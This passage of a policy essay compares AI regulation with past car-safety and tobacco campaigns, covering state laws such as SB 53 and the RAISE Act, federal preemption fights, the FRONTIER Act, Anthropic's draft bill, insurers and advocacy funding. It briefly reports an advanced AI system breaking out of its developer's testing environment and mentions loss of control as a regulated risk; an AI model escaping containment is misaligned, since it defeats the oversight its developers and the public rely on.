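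New York and other states were soon considering emission rules too. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued that this prospect led carmakers to support federal regulation, which they had previously opposed. In October 1965, a federal law authorised national emission standards. The first standards applied to 1968 models and were close to what California already required.

The 1965 law did not clearly stop states from going further, so the industry asked Congress for explicit preemption. The Air Quality Act of November 1967 barred every state except California from setting its own standards for new cars. George Murphy, a California Republican, won the exemption in the Senate. John Dingell, a Democrat from Michigan, where the carmakers were based, got a House committee to weaken it, but California's representatives restored it on the House floor. California held 38 of the 435 House seats, and a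 smaller state might well have lost.

California still has to ask the federal government for a waiver each time it wants a stricter rule, and it has received more than 100. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards as long as they copied them exactly, and more than a dozen have done so. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules, which gives them much of the uniformity they wanted, and California can keep trying out stricter ones. But the arrangement depends on federal cooperation. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling three waivers, including one for California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, and California sued.

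### Local smoking ordinances

California's anti-smoking groups turned to local government after losing statewide votes in 1978 and 1980. They had an early success in 1983, when San Francisco voters kept the city's workplace smoking law. The tobacco industry could afford good lobbyists in every state capital, but it struggled to cover hundreds of city councils, whose members often knew the campaigners personally. "We could never win at the local level," Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, told the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1995. Nancy Rigotti and Chris Pashos, in *No-Smoking Laws in the United States* (1991), found that by July 1989 some 500 cities restricted smoking, about half of all cities with at least 25,000 people.

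The industry responded by backing weak state laws that stopped cities from passing stronger ones. Florida adopted one in 1985 and called it the Clean Indoor Air Act, so legislators who voted for it could claim to have protected non-smokers. By the end of 1998, about 30 states had at least one preemptive provision in their tobacco laws, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

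In 1994 the California legislature banned smoking in most enclosed workplaces, replacing many weaker local rules with one statewide standard. Proposition 188, which tobacco companies put on the ballot that year, would have replaced the new ban and more than 200 local ordinances with looser statewide rules, but voters rejected it. Supporters of either measure could say that businesses needed one clear standard.

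Where a weak preemptive law passed, campaigners needed years to undo it. Florida got smoke-free workplaces only in 2002, 17 years after its preemptive law, when 71% of voters approved a constitutional amendment. The number of states that blocked local smoking rules for workplaces or restaurants fell from 19 at the end of 2004 to 12 at the end of 2009. A campaign that accepts a weak preemptive law as better than nothing may be unable to replace it for a generation.

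### What the state AI laws require

States now play the role in AI regulation that cities played in tobacco control. A city has little power over a model that a company trains elsewhere, but California is home to most of the leading American developers, and New York is too large a market for them to leave.

The first big attempt was Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

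Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and so might give the public a false sense of security. That can't have been his whole reason, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models. SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, and New York's RAISE Act ended up similar to SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) | RAISE Act (signed December 2025) |
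|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has duties** | Developers, companies that rent out computing power, auditors | Developers only | Developers only |
| **Published safety plan** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models** | Yes | No | Cut before signing |
| **Evaluation by outsiders** | Required | Company says whether it used any | Company says whether it used any |
| **Ability to shut a model down** | Required | No | No |
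| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | Yes | Cut before signing |
| **Time limit for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |

SB 53 also lost provisions on its way through the legislature. Wiener added mandatory outside evaluation in July 2025, but legislators removed it before the final version. They also dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would have answered Newsom's objection to SB 1047 by letting the attorney general ask legislators to extend the law to dangerous smaller developers.

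Some changes made the laws stronger. California added a developer losing control of its model to the dangers its law covers, and lowered the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50. New York later copied both changes. In 2026 Illinois approved SB 315, which requires outside evaluation. This suggests that a state can sometimes pass a provision the industry has defeated elsewhere, once the basic law has become familiar.

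### Whether the laws bind anyone

On a sceptical view, developers gave up almost nothing. CSIS finds that strict state bills failed while those that matched industry practice became law. Under SB 53 and RAISE, each company writes its own safety plan and chooses its own thresholds for unacceptable risk. If the 1966 car safety law had worked this way, General Motors would have had to publish and follow its own policy on steering columns.

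The laws may also miss many frontier models. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and their main duties fall on developers with revenue of at least $500 million a year. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three models had passed the computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Developers rarely publish these figures, so the count could be wrong, but if it is right, the laws have an obvious gap because they hardly apply to Anthropic or Google.

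Supporters reply that it matters whether a promise is legally binding. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as turning years of voluntary commitments into something the state can monitor and enforce. Before the law, a company under pressure from a rival could quietly drop its safety plan.

Existing practice also varied more than the sceptics imply. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only three of seven leading firms reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities such as helping with bioterrorism. A law requiring what the best companies already did would have been a real change for the other four.

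The sceptics have a better case than the supporters only for the most careful companies. The laws' largest effect may be indirect. Technology companies tried so hard to override state laws that they probably either found them burdensome or feared what the states would pass next.

### The 99 to 1 vote and the president's order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies lobbied for the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, opposed it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas agreed on a five-year version with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but Blackburn pulled out. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

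That total overstates how solid the opposition was. Cruz voted for removal once the moratorium was certain to lose. The proposal was so broad that it threatened laws protecting children and laws against copying singers' voices, which mattered especially to a senator from Tennessee. Many of its opponents had no particular interest in catastrophic risk. A bill that spared child safety laws and overrode only state laws on frontier models might not face the same coalition, and later drafts in Congress have taken that form.

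President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, the month New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to limit federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant may discourage state legislators from regulating AI.

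White House pressure stopped a frontier AI bill in Utah that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed in 2026. The bill died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter calling it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Opposing the White House on AI did not end Fiefia's career, as he later unseated a sitting state senator. Illinois, which Democrats control, passed its law despite the pressure.

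The administration has offered little to replace the state rules it wants to remove. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a light national law that would preempt existing and future state rules. After Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software flaws by itself, officials considered requiring developers to submit models for government review before release. However, the order issued in June made the review voluntary.

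### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The developers' requests changed as the states kept legislating. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. By June 2026 it was proposing what it called "reverse federalism", a national law built from recent and pending state ones (Khan 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The carmakers made much the same move in 1965.

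The same week, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Trahan's office, lists a California law that makes developers summarise their training data among those the draft would override. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it, partly because it would override too many state laws.

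Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising it. On 23 July they and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It became the main frontier AI bill before Congress, and its text goes well beyond SB 53 and RAISE (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

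- Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also face a verifier, licensed by the government, who judges whether the plan is good enough.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day.

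In exchange, states could no longer impose new duties on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or publishing information about catastrophic risk. They could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws such as consumer protection laws.

Many critics of the June draft came to support the new version. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", a remark included in *What They’re Saying*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Trahan's office was collecting favorable comments, but it also included one from Nathan Calvin of Encode, who thought important problems remained. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

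State laws probably helped the critics get these changes, because the critics could reasonably say that having no federal law was better than having a bad one. But state laws weren't the only cause. In the week the bill appeared, an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment, and one of the bill's Republican sponsors cited the incident as a reason to act.

The bill's preemption clause still has serious weaknesses. Its ban on state rules has no end date, whereas the June draft's would have lasted three years. The ban would also start without delay, while developers would have at least a year to publish their federal safety plans, so the state rules could disappear before anything replaced them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies auditing, asked Congress to close this gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act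 Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. SB 53's whistleblower protections might survive, since whistleblowing isn't clearly within any of the three areas.

Officials could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, a problem that has received less attention. As developers learn to build powerful models with less computing power, more of those models could fall below the threshold. A dangerous model could then escape the federal duties, and because the ban on state rules covers AI developers of any size, no state could require its developer to publish a plan or accept an audit.

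### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would cancel roughly the same state laws as FRONTIER and give the public less in return (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Like FRONTIER, it requires outside evaluators, but they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

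The two bills differ most on how the government could stop a dangerous model. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order first and defend it later. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court that a model imminently threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026). The court would have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer and its users, but Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of not blocking it.

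The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a frontier model would probably become harder to get. The draft resembles the weak national law in the invented example, because some of the protections the public would lose already exist.

Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, models escaping containment, and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic could also argue that a court is a sensible check on an administration that might use emergency powers to punish a company it dislikes. That argument would justify a quick review by a judge, but not forbidding the department to set standards for evaluators.

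FRONTIER faces resistance from both sides of the preemption debate. Many companies want preemption, but Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

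Congress had not passed FRONTIER by early December. The bill will expire if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors would then have to start again with Democrats in the majority and a president who can veto what Congress passes. Delay also has a downside for the developers, because Michigan and Massachusetts are considering their own frontier AI bills, and Michigan's would require outside evaluation.

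## Insurers and dissenting firms

Campaigners have gained from disagreements between companies. Car insurers paid for crash injuries, so they fought carmakers for more than a decade to make airbags mandatory. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 tobacco law while its main rivals opposed it.

### Why a divided industry is easier to beat

Legislators usually know less about a product than the companies that make it. If every company says a rule is impossible, a senator who doubts them has little evidence to challenge them with. If one company disagrees, the senator can hear two expert accounts and use each to question the other. The dissenting company can also give advocates money, data and engineers they would otherwise lack.

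A business ally also avoids the free rider problem. If a rule would save an insurer $100 million a year in claims, a $1 million lawsuit is worth bringing even if it raises the rule's chance of survival by little more than one percentage point. A driver who would save a few dollars has no such reason to sue. In James Q. Wilson's terms, the insurer moves the issue from entrepreneurial to interest group politics, because the rule's beneficiaries now include a party with a large stake.

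In *American Business and Political Power*, a study of postwar lawmaking, Mark Smith found that business lost legislative battles unless the public supported it. Business was more likely to lose when it was united than when it was divided, as Graham Wilson (2001) explains in a review of the book with the same title. This seems to contradict the common view that a group needs both resources and unity to be powerful. Mizruchi (2007), in *Power without Efficacy*, traces that view to the political scientist Robert Dahl.

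As with the Chamber of Commerce, the issues that unite business also mobilise its opponents and get the most press coverage. Unity is therefore a sign that business faces a hard fight, and probably not the reason it loses. The finding also concerns business as a whole, so it does not suggest that carmakers would have done worse on airbags with the insurers on their side.

Smith worried that business had too much power over technical questions where it faced no serious opposition. Insurers can provide that opposition because they have their own experts and a financial reason to keep following an issue after the public loses interest.

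### Why insurers wanted airbags

Three associations representing 80% of the American car insurance market founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. At first it supported other organisations' safety work. In 1969 it became a research body under William Haddon, a doctor who had been the first head of the federal car safety agency. Its staff collected data on crashes and repair costs. By IIHS's own count, member companies have given the institute and its sister organisation a total of $600 million, far more than volunteer groups could have raised for crash research.

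The 1966 safety law had put seat belts in new cars, but most people did not wear them. Airbags inflate automatically in a crash, so they protect even people who are not wearing seat belts. In 1969 the government proposed requiring "passive restraints", meaning airbags or other devices that work without the passenger's help.

*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) gives a detailed history of the dispute. Martin Albaum was an insurance executive and sat on the institute's board, but he reports the carmakers' arguments at length. The carmakers disagreed at first. In June 1970 General Motors (GM), whose president disliked seat belts, said it could make airbags standard in all its cars by the autumn of 1974. At the same meeting Ford showed films of crash tests in which airbags had failed, and asked for much more testing. GM later turned against an airbag requirement too.

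Officials imposed, postponed, suspended and reissued the passive-restraint rule during the 1970s. The 1977 version let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts, which stay attached to the door and need no buckling. It would have applied to large cars from model year 1982 and to all cars by model year 1984. In 1980 the safety agency estimated that passive restraints would save 9,000 lives a year once every car had them.

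President Reagan's administration moved to delay the rule in 1981 and considered dropping it. Insurers paid William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, to calculate the costs and benefits. He estimated that dropping the rule would leave the country about $4.5 billion worse off, but later lowered the figure to $2.5 billion. His analysis differed from the agency's mainly in assuming that 60% of people would use automatic belts, while the agency thought the figure could be anywhere from 15% to 60%. Officials now had to defend their range in public against a former member of the Council of Economic Advisers.

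The insurers' evidence was not neutral. Henry Grabowski, an economist whose study had no sponsor, found large net benefits from automatic belts but almost none from airbags, because airbags cost so much. State Farm, one of the largest insurers, refused to give discounts for cars with airbags until it had enough claims data, though its competitor Nationwide already gave them. The government's lawyers later used this caution against State Farm.

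Insurers stood to gain only part of what the rule was worth. In 1983 the Department of Transportation estimated that airbags, which would cost about $320, would save $72 to $215 in insurance costs over a car's life, depending on how well they worked. The larger benefit was fewer deaths and serious injuries, which insurance premiums reflect poorly.

### State Farm goes to court

In October 1981 Raymond Peck, the head of the safety agency, revoked the rule. Manufacturers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and drivers could detach most of them and leave them detached. Peck argued that the rule would cost about $1 billion a year and might not get many more people to wear belts.

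Allstate had led the insurers on airbags for nearly a decade, but its chairman did not want to lead an attack on the new administration. State Farm had been less committed to airbags, but its general counsel persuaded the chief executive to sue by pointing to the lives at stake and the money the company would save. The lawsuit needed only one large insurer willing to confront the president.

Federal courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", which can mean that the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradicted its evidence. The carmakers argued that judges should review the repeal of a rule as leniently as a refusal to write one.

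The Supreme Court rejected that argument on 24 June 1983. Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, wrote that an agency could change its mind but had to give a reasoned explanation. All nine justices agreed that the agency had failed to do so. If people would detach their belts, the obvious answer was to require airbags, which the agency still considered effective. Yet "not one sentence" of its explanation discussed that option.

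White also held that the carmakers' choice of a weaker device did not justify dropping the rule. In a passage Albaum quotes, he wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost".

The justices split five to four over automatic belts. The majority thought the agency had dismissed them too quickly, because a driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, so laziness would increase its use. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the other four, thought the agency had adequately explained its doubts about the belts. He added that the election of a new president was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise a rule's costs and benefits.

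The Court sent the matter back to the agency without ordering anyone to install airbags, so the agency could still have revoked the rule with a better explanation. But James Burnley, the transport department's general counsel, concluded that rewriting the old justification would not work, because the law put safety first and the department could not easily explain why it was giving up a device that saved lives.

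### How airbags reached every car

In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, reissued the requirement. It would apply to 10% of each manufacturer's cars from September 1986 and to all of them from September 1989. But she would cancel it if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed seat belt laws that met certain conditions. Insurers called this the "trapdoor".

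The carmakers founded a lobbying organisation, Traffic Safety Now, to promote state seat belt laws. Kelley points out that they had earlier said wearing a belt was up to the motorist. The insurers could hardly oppose laws that saved lives, so they and other airbag supporters lobbied for versions that failed at least one of Dole's conditions. New Jersey, for example, set a maximum fine of $20, below Dole's required minimum of $25. State Farm's law firm suggested a clause in California's law that would repeal it if the federal government counted it towards the two-thirds. By September 1986, laws covering half the country's population apparently failed to qualify. The two-thirds threshold was never met, so Americans got both seat belt laws and the federal rule.

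Ford then broke with the other carmakers. In 1986 it asked for more time to develop passenger airbags, and said in return it would probably put driver airbags in most of its American-made family cars by the 1990 model year. The IIHS board supported the request. Joan Claybrook and Clarence Ditlow, the head of the Center for Auto Safety, opposed it because they thought Ford could afford to develop both at once. The government agreed to the delay in 1987, and GM announced plans that could put driver airbags in nearly three million cars by the 1992 model year.

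In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags in all new cars and light trucks by September 1998. That deadline fell 29 years after the first proposal. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) studies the safety agency's retreat from forcing new technology on carmakers. Mashaw and Harfst argue in it that deferring to the industry's timetable may have led to more deaths.

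State Farm's lawsuit probably brought airbags to ordinary cars years earlier, because without it Ford would have had no federal deadline to bargain over. Airbags might have spread without the insurers, since Mercedes-Benz offered them in the United States from 1983 and they sold well. But Mercedes made expensive cars, and in 1981 GM had said it would offer airbags only in large cars and only if foreign competitors did.

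Ford warned in 1970 that an inflating airbag could kill a child standing close to it, and passenger airbags later did kill children. Kelley blames carmakers for neglecting airbag design while they fought the rule. Even if that is true, the insurers' financial interest in fewer injuries did not guarantee that they understood every risk of the airbags they promoted.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

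In the 1990s Philip Morris and other cigarette companies sued to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating tobacco under existing law. They won in the Supreme Court in 2000. Philip Morris then began to support a new law that would give the FDA this power, and by 2004 it was backing the same bill as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading advocacy group.

Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes. Its largest rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's best-known brand, and argued that limits on advertising would make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from Marlboro. New products would also need FDA approval unless they were substantially equivalent to ones already on sale in February 2007. Such rules are easier for an established leader to handle than for a challenger.

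One reading is that Philip Morris was a useful ally. With its support, legislators no longer faced a united industry, and much of the remaining opposition came from North Carolina, where both rivals were based. Kay Hagan of North Carolina was the only Senate Democrat to vote against the bill. The law gave the FDA real powers, such as ordering companies to reduce the nicotine in cigarettes.

The other reading is that Philip Morris shaped the law for its own benefit. Congress barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or cutting their nicotine to zero, and exempted menthol from a ban on flavoured cigarettes. In *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005), Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone found from the company's internal documents that it hoped regulation would improve its public image and its position in lawsuits.

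Philip Morris's support for the bill doesn't show which reading is right, because we would expect it under either one. The company's response to rules that threatened its own sales is better evidence. It stayed out when its rivals sued over the law's advertising limits in 2009 and over graphic health warnings in 2011. But in 2015 it joined them in suing the FDA over when a company needed approval to change a product's label. It had accepted the law but still resisted some of the ways the FDA applied it.

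Market share is weaker evidence. Philip Morris kept about half the market for years after the 2009 law, as its rivals had predicted, but it already held about half before the law.

The two readings are compatible. Health groups got an agency with powers they had failed to win for decades, and Philip Morris got rules it could live with. The law's value to the public depended on how much its text had been weakened to win the company's support. The limits on the FDA's power were a real concession, but without Philip Morris the groups might have had to wait years for any federal law.

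### Anthropic and its rivals

Among the leading AI developers, Anthropic has been the most consistent supporter of binding rules. In August 2024 it told Governor Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who ran the developer xAI, supported it. In June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and in September the company endorsed SB 53. It has also given money to a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

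OpenAI's position has changed more. In August 2025 it asked California to treat developers as complying with state law if they had accepted similar European or federal commitments. By June 2026 it was proposing a national law based on state ones. When a company says a safety plan is too burdensome, an official can now reply that a direct competitor already publishes one and thinks the law should require it.

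Anthropic also has commercial reasons to want such laws. It sells mainly to businesses, which may pay more for a model they trust, and it already does much of the testing that the laws would require. Rivals that do less would have to spend more to comply. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

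SB 53 is weak evidence that Anthropic wants to keep out small competitors, because the law's main duties apply only to large developers. The law could still disadvantage competitors of Anthropic's size, since Epoch AI's estimates suggest that it covers some of their models but none of Anthropic's.

Anthropic has also bargained over how strict the rules should be. Before giving SB 1047 qualified support, it asked for changes to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred, and Scott Wiener made several of them. The federal bill it circulated in 2026 was weaker than FRONTIER in several ways.

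The evidence so far suggests that Anthropic is an ally with limits. It supported rules when most of its competitors did not, and it took some risk by opposing the White House on state laws while seeking government business. There is little evidence that it would support letting officials halt one of its models without first going to court. Campaigners can use its testimony that safety plans are practical, but they will need other experts on the rules it resists.

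### What insurers have done about AI

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by limiting what they might have to pay. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers, including AIG and W.R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

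Other companies are selling AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses caused by an AI product's mistakes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up whose founders include a former Anthropic employee, has published a safety standard for AI agents and combines insurance with audits against that standard. The company is the nearest equivalent to IIHS, although it deals mainly with businesses that use AI agents and not with how developers train frontier models.

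No major insurer has campaigned prominently for frontier AI safety rules the way State Farm did for car safety. Car insurers could not exclude crash injuries, because paying for them was a large part of their business. An insurer worried about AI can refuse to cover it, which is cheaper than fighting the technology industry. AI insurers also have little of the claims data that made IIHS persuasive. The lawsuits against chatbot developers may eventually supply some, if insurers have to pay for settlements.

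### Why catastrophic losses are different

Insurance works best when many customers face small risks that are largely independent. If a million drivers each have a 1% chance of a $10,000 claim, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 2% or 3%. It can charge each driver a little over $100 and be confident of having enough to pay the claims.

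A frontier model can fail for thousands of customers on the same day because they all use the same software. The losses could also exceed what insurers can pay. To cover a developer with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage this year, an insurer would need $10 trillion available in case it happened. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion in combined capital.

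Insurers therefore cap what they will pay. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to about $300 million for new AI risks. With that cap, the insurer's expected loss from the same catastrophe is only $300,000 a year. The insurer has a reason to care about ordinary mistakes and lawsuits, but almost none to pay for research or lobbying to prevent the catastrophe.

Insurers faced a similar problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many of them stopped covering terrorism and lobbied for the government to share future losses. Congress agreed in 2002. The insurers mainly asked for public money because it solved their own problem more directly than better security would have.

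A government could still give insurers a larger role by making cover compulsory. American nuclear operators must carry liability insurance, and their insurers inspect the plants, while federal law limits how much the industry must pay after an accident. AI insurers might likewise inspect developers if the law required developers to buy cover. But campaigners would first have to win that law, without the kind of help State Farm gave airbag campaigners.

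## Who paid for the advocates

State Farm could pay for its own lawsuit over airbags, but most public-interest groups relied on donors. In the early 1970s their largest donor was the Ford Foundation, a charity whose wealth came from shares in the Ford Motor Company. Grants like the foundation's paid lawyers to watch a government agency for years after the press had lost interest. They did much less to help pass the first safety laws, because most of the money came later.

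### The first victories came before most of the money

Nader had no organisation in 1966. He lived on a consultancy at the Department of Labor and freelance journalism, as Bollier recounts in *Citizen Action and Other Big Ideas* (2004). His first group, the Center for Study of Responsive Law, found a permanent home only in 1969, according to its own published history, with help from donors including Gordon Sherman, who ran the Midas chain of car repair shops.

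| Law | Who paid for most of the work behind it | Role of foundation grants |
|---|---|---|
| **Car safety, 1966** | Universities, government departments, Nader himself | Very small |
| **Clean air, 1970** | Congress, Earth Day's donors, Nader's Center | Moderate |
| **Consumer products, 1972** | Congress, through its temporary commission | Small |
| **Tobacco, 2009** | Health charities, state governments, one large foundation | Large |

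The money generally came later, but the Clean Air Act is a partial exception. The Center produced *Vanishing Air*, the report that embarrassed Senator Muskie in May 1970. The new environmental law firms also formed before most of the decade's safety and environmental laws, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship.

Grants mattered more once a law had passed. Time's *Nader's Conglomerate* (1973) reports that Public Citizen, another of Nader's groups, was supporting four young lawyers who sued the car safety agency because its standards for used cars were two years overdue. The press rarely covers delays like that, so a campaign needs someone whose job is to notice them.

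The Center's money went further because it paid its investigators only $150 to $300 a month. In its second summer, 30,000 people applied for 200 places. Many of the investigators were law students who could have earned far more elsewhere, so in effect they also helped fund the work.

### What the Ford Foundation paid for and what it demanded

The Ford Foundation launched the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) in 1970 with $410,000 and had given it $2.6 million by 1977, according to Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which began in 1967 as a campaign against the pesticide DDT, received $994,000 from Ford between 1971 and 1977.

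Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Invents Advocacy Philanthropy* cites a 1975 survey of 86 public-interest law groups, which together employed 589 lawyers. Donors had given the groups $61 million over five years, more than half of it from the Ford Foundation. That averages about $140,000 a year for each group, much less than an industry's legal budget but enough to keep a small office open.

The grants came with conditions, which the historian Paul Sabin describes in *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (2015). Ford created the NRDC by forcing two groups of lawyers to merge. It withheld its first grant to the Center for Law and Social Policy (CLASP), a public-interest law firm in Washington, for more than a year, until the firm had added establishment lawyers to its board and proved itself with money from smaller foundations. Ford also wanted Bruce Terris, one of CLASP's founders,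 to resign as a local Democratic Party chairman or leave the firm, and he left before the grant arrived.

Victor Yannacone, EDF's combative first lawyer, complained that the group had pushed him out to please the Ford Foundation. The foundation's staff did distrust him as a man who "could not be advised, guided or controlled", but he also disagreed with his colleagues about other things.

Four senior lawyers advised the Ford Foundation on the whole programme and reviewed each group's board and the committee that chose its cases. One of them, William Gossett, had been the Ford Motor Company's chief lawyer. A foundation official said these advisers helped "tranquilize the doubters".

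The Ford Foundation had reason to be nervous. In 1967 it paid for a voter registration drive in Cleveland that many people thought helped elect the city's mayor, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation*. It also gave travel grants to former aides of Robert Kennedy. Members of Congress questioned its president about such grants in February 1969, and later that year Congress restricted foundations' political activities. Respectable boards therefore protected the law firms as well as the foundation.

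### The 1970 tax dispute

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, nearly ended the programme at the start. The law firms needed charitable status so that donors could deduct gifts from their taxable income and foundations could fund the firms without extra supervision. In 1970 the IRS refused this status for the NRDC's legal work. Its staff accepted that lawsuits for poor people or for civil rights were charitable, but doubted that lawsuits on behalf of the public as a whole were. They also suspected that a donor might use a group to pursue a private dispute.

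On 9 October the IRS announced a 60-day review of all charities that brought such cases. Some of the protests came from President Nixon's own side. The heads of his Council on Environmental Quality and his new Environmental Protection Agency defended the groups, and Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, sent Nixon a telegram asking him to have the decision reversed. Sabin found that the White House was pressing the IRS to act against left-wing organisations, but found no document naming these law firms as targets.

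The IRS gave way on 12 November, almost four weeks early, and published eight guidelines, which Environmental Law Reporter reprinted in *IRS Issues New Guidelines Applicable to Public Interest Law Firms* (1971). The most important required a group to

- represent a broad public interest, and normally stay out of private disputes in which the parties could afford lawyers;
- accept fees only under procedures that the IRS had approved;
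- report each year which cases it had brought and why they helped the public;
- have a board that its own staff and lawyers did not control.

The guidelines secured the groups' status but restricted their freedom to charge clients, which made them more dependent on donors. The groups also had to follow the usual limits on lobbying by charities. Lawsuits and petitions to agencies did not count as lobbying, so a foundation could fund those far more easily than it could fund a campaign in Congress.

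### Settlements, student fees, post and court awards

In August 1970, General Motors (GM) agreed to pay Nader $425,000 to settle his privacy lawsuit, without admitting guilt, according to Time's *Nader v. G.M. (Contd.)*. That was about 63 times what the detectives had cost. The Harvard Crimson reported that he would use the money for "continuous legal monitoring" of GM. The Center was already open by then, although popular accounts sometimes credit the settlement with creating his first organisation.

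After Nader deducted his legal costs, the settlement paid for projects that included investigating GM, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Nader v. General Motors Corp., 1970*. It probably also helped his Public Interest Research Group in Washington, which started that year with 13 lawyers earning $4,500 a year each. Half of the settlement would have covered their combined salaries of $58,500 a year for more than three years.

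Students paid for a separate network of state research groups. *The Citizen Movement Expands* (2004) explains that if most students on a campus voted for a group, the college added $2 to $5 a year to every student's bill, and those who objected could opt out. At the University of Minnesota, 60% of the 42,000 students signed petitions for a group within two weeks. If 90% of all students there had paid $3 a year, the group would have raised about $113,000 annually. By 1973 there were 41 student groups in 16 states.

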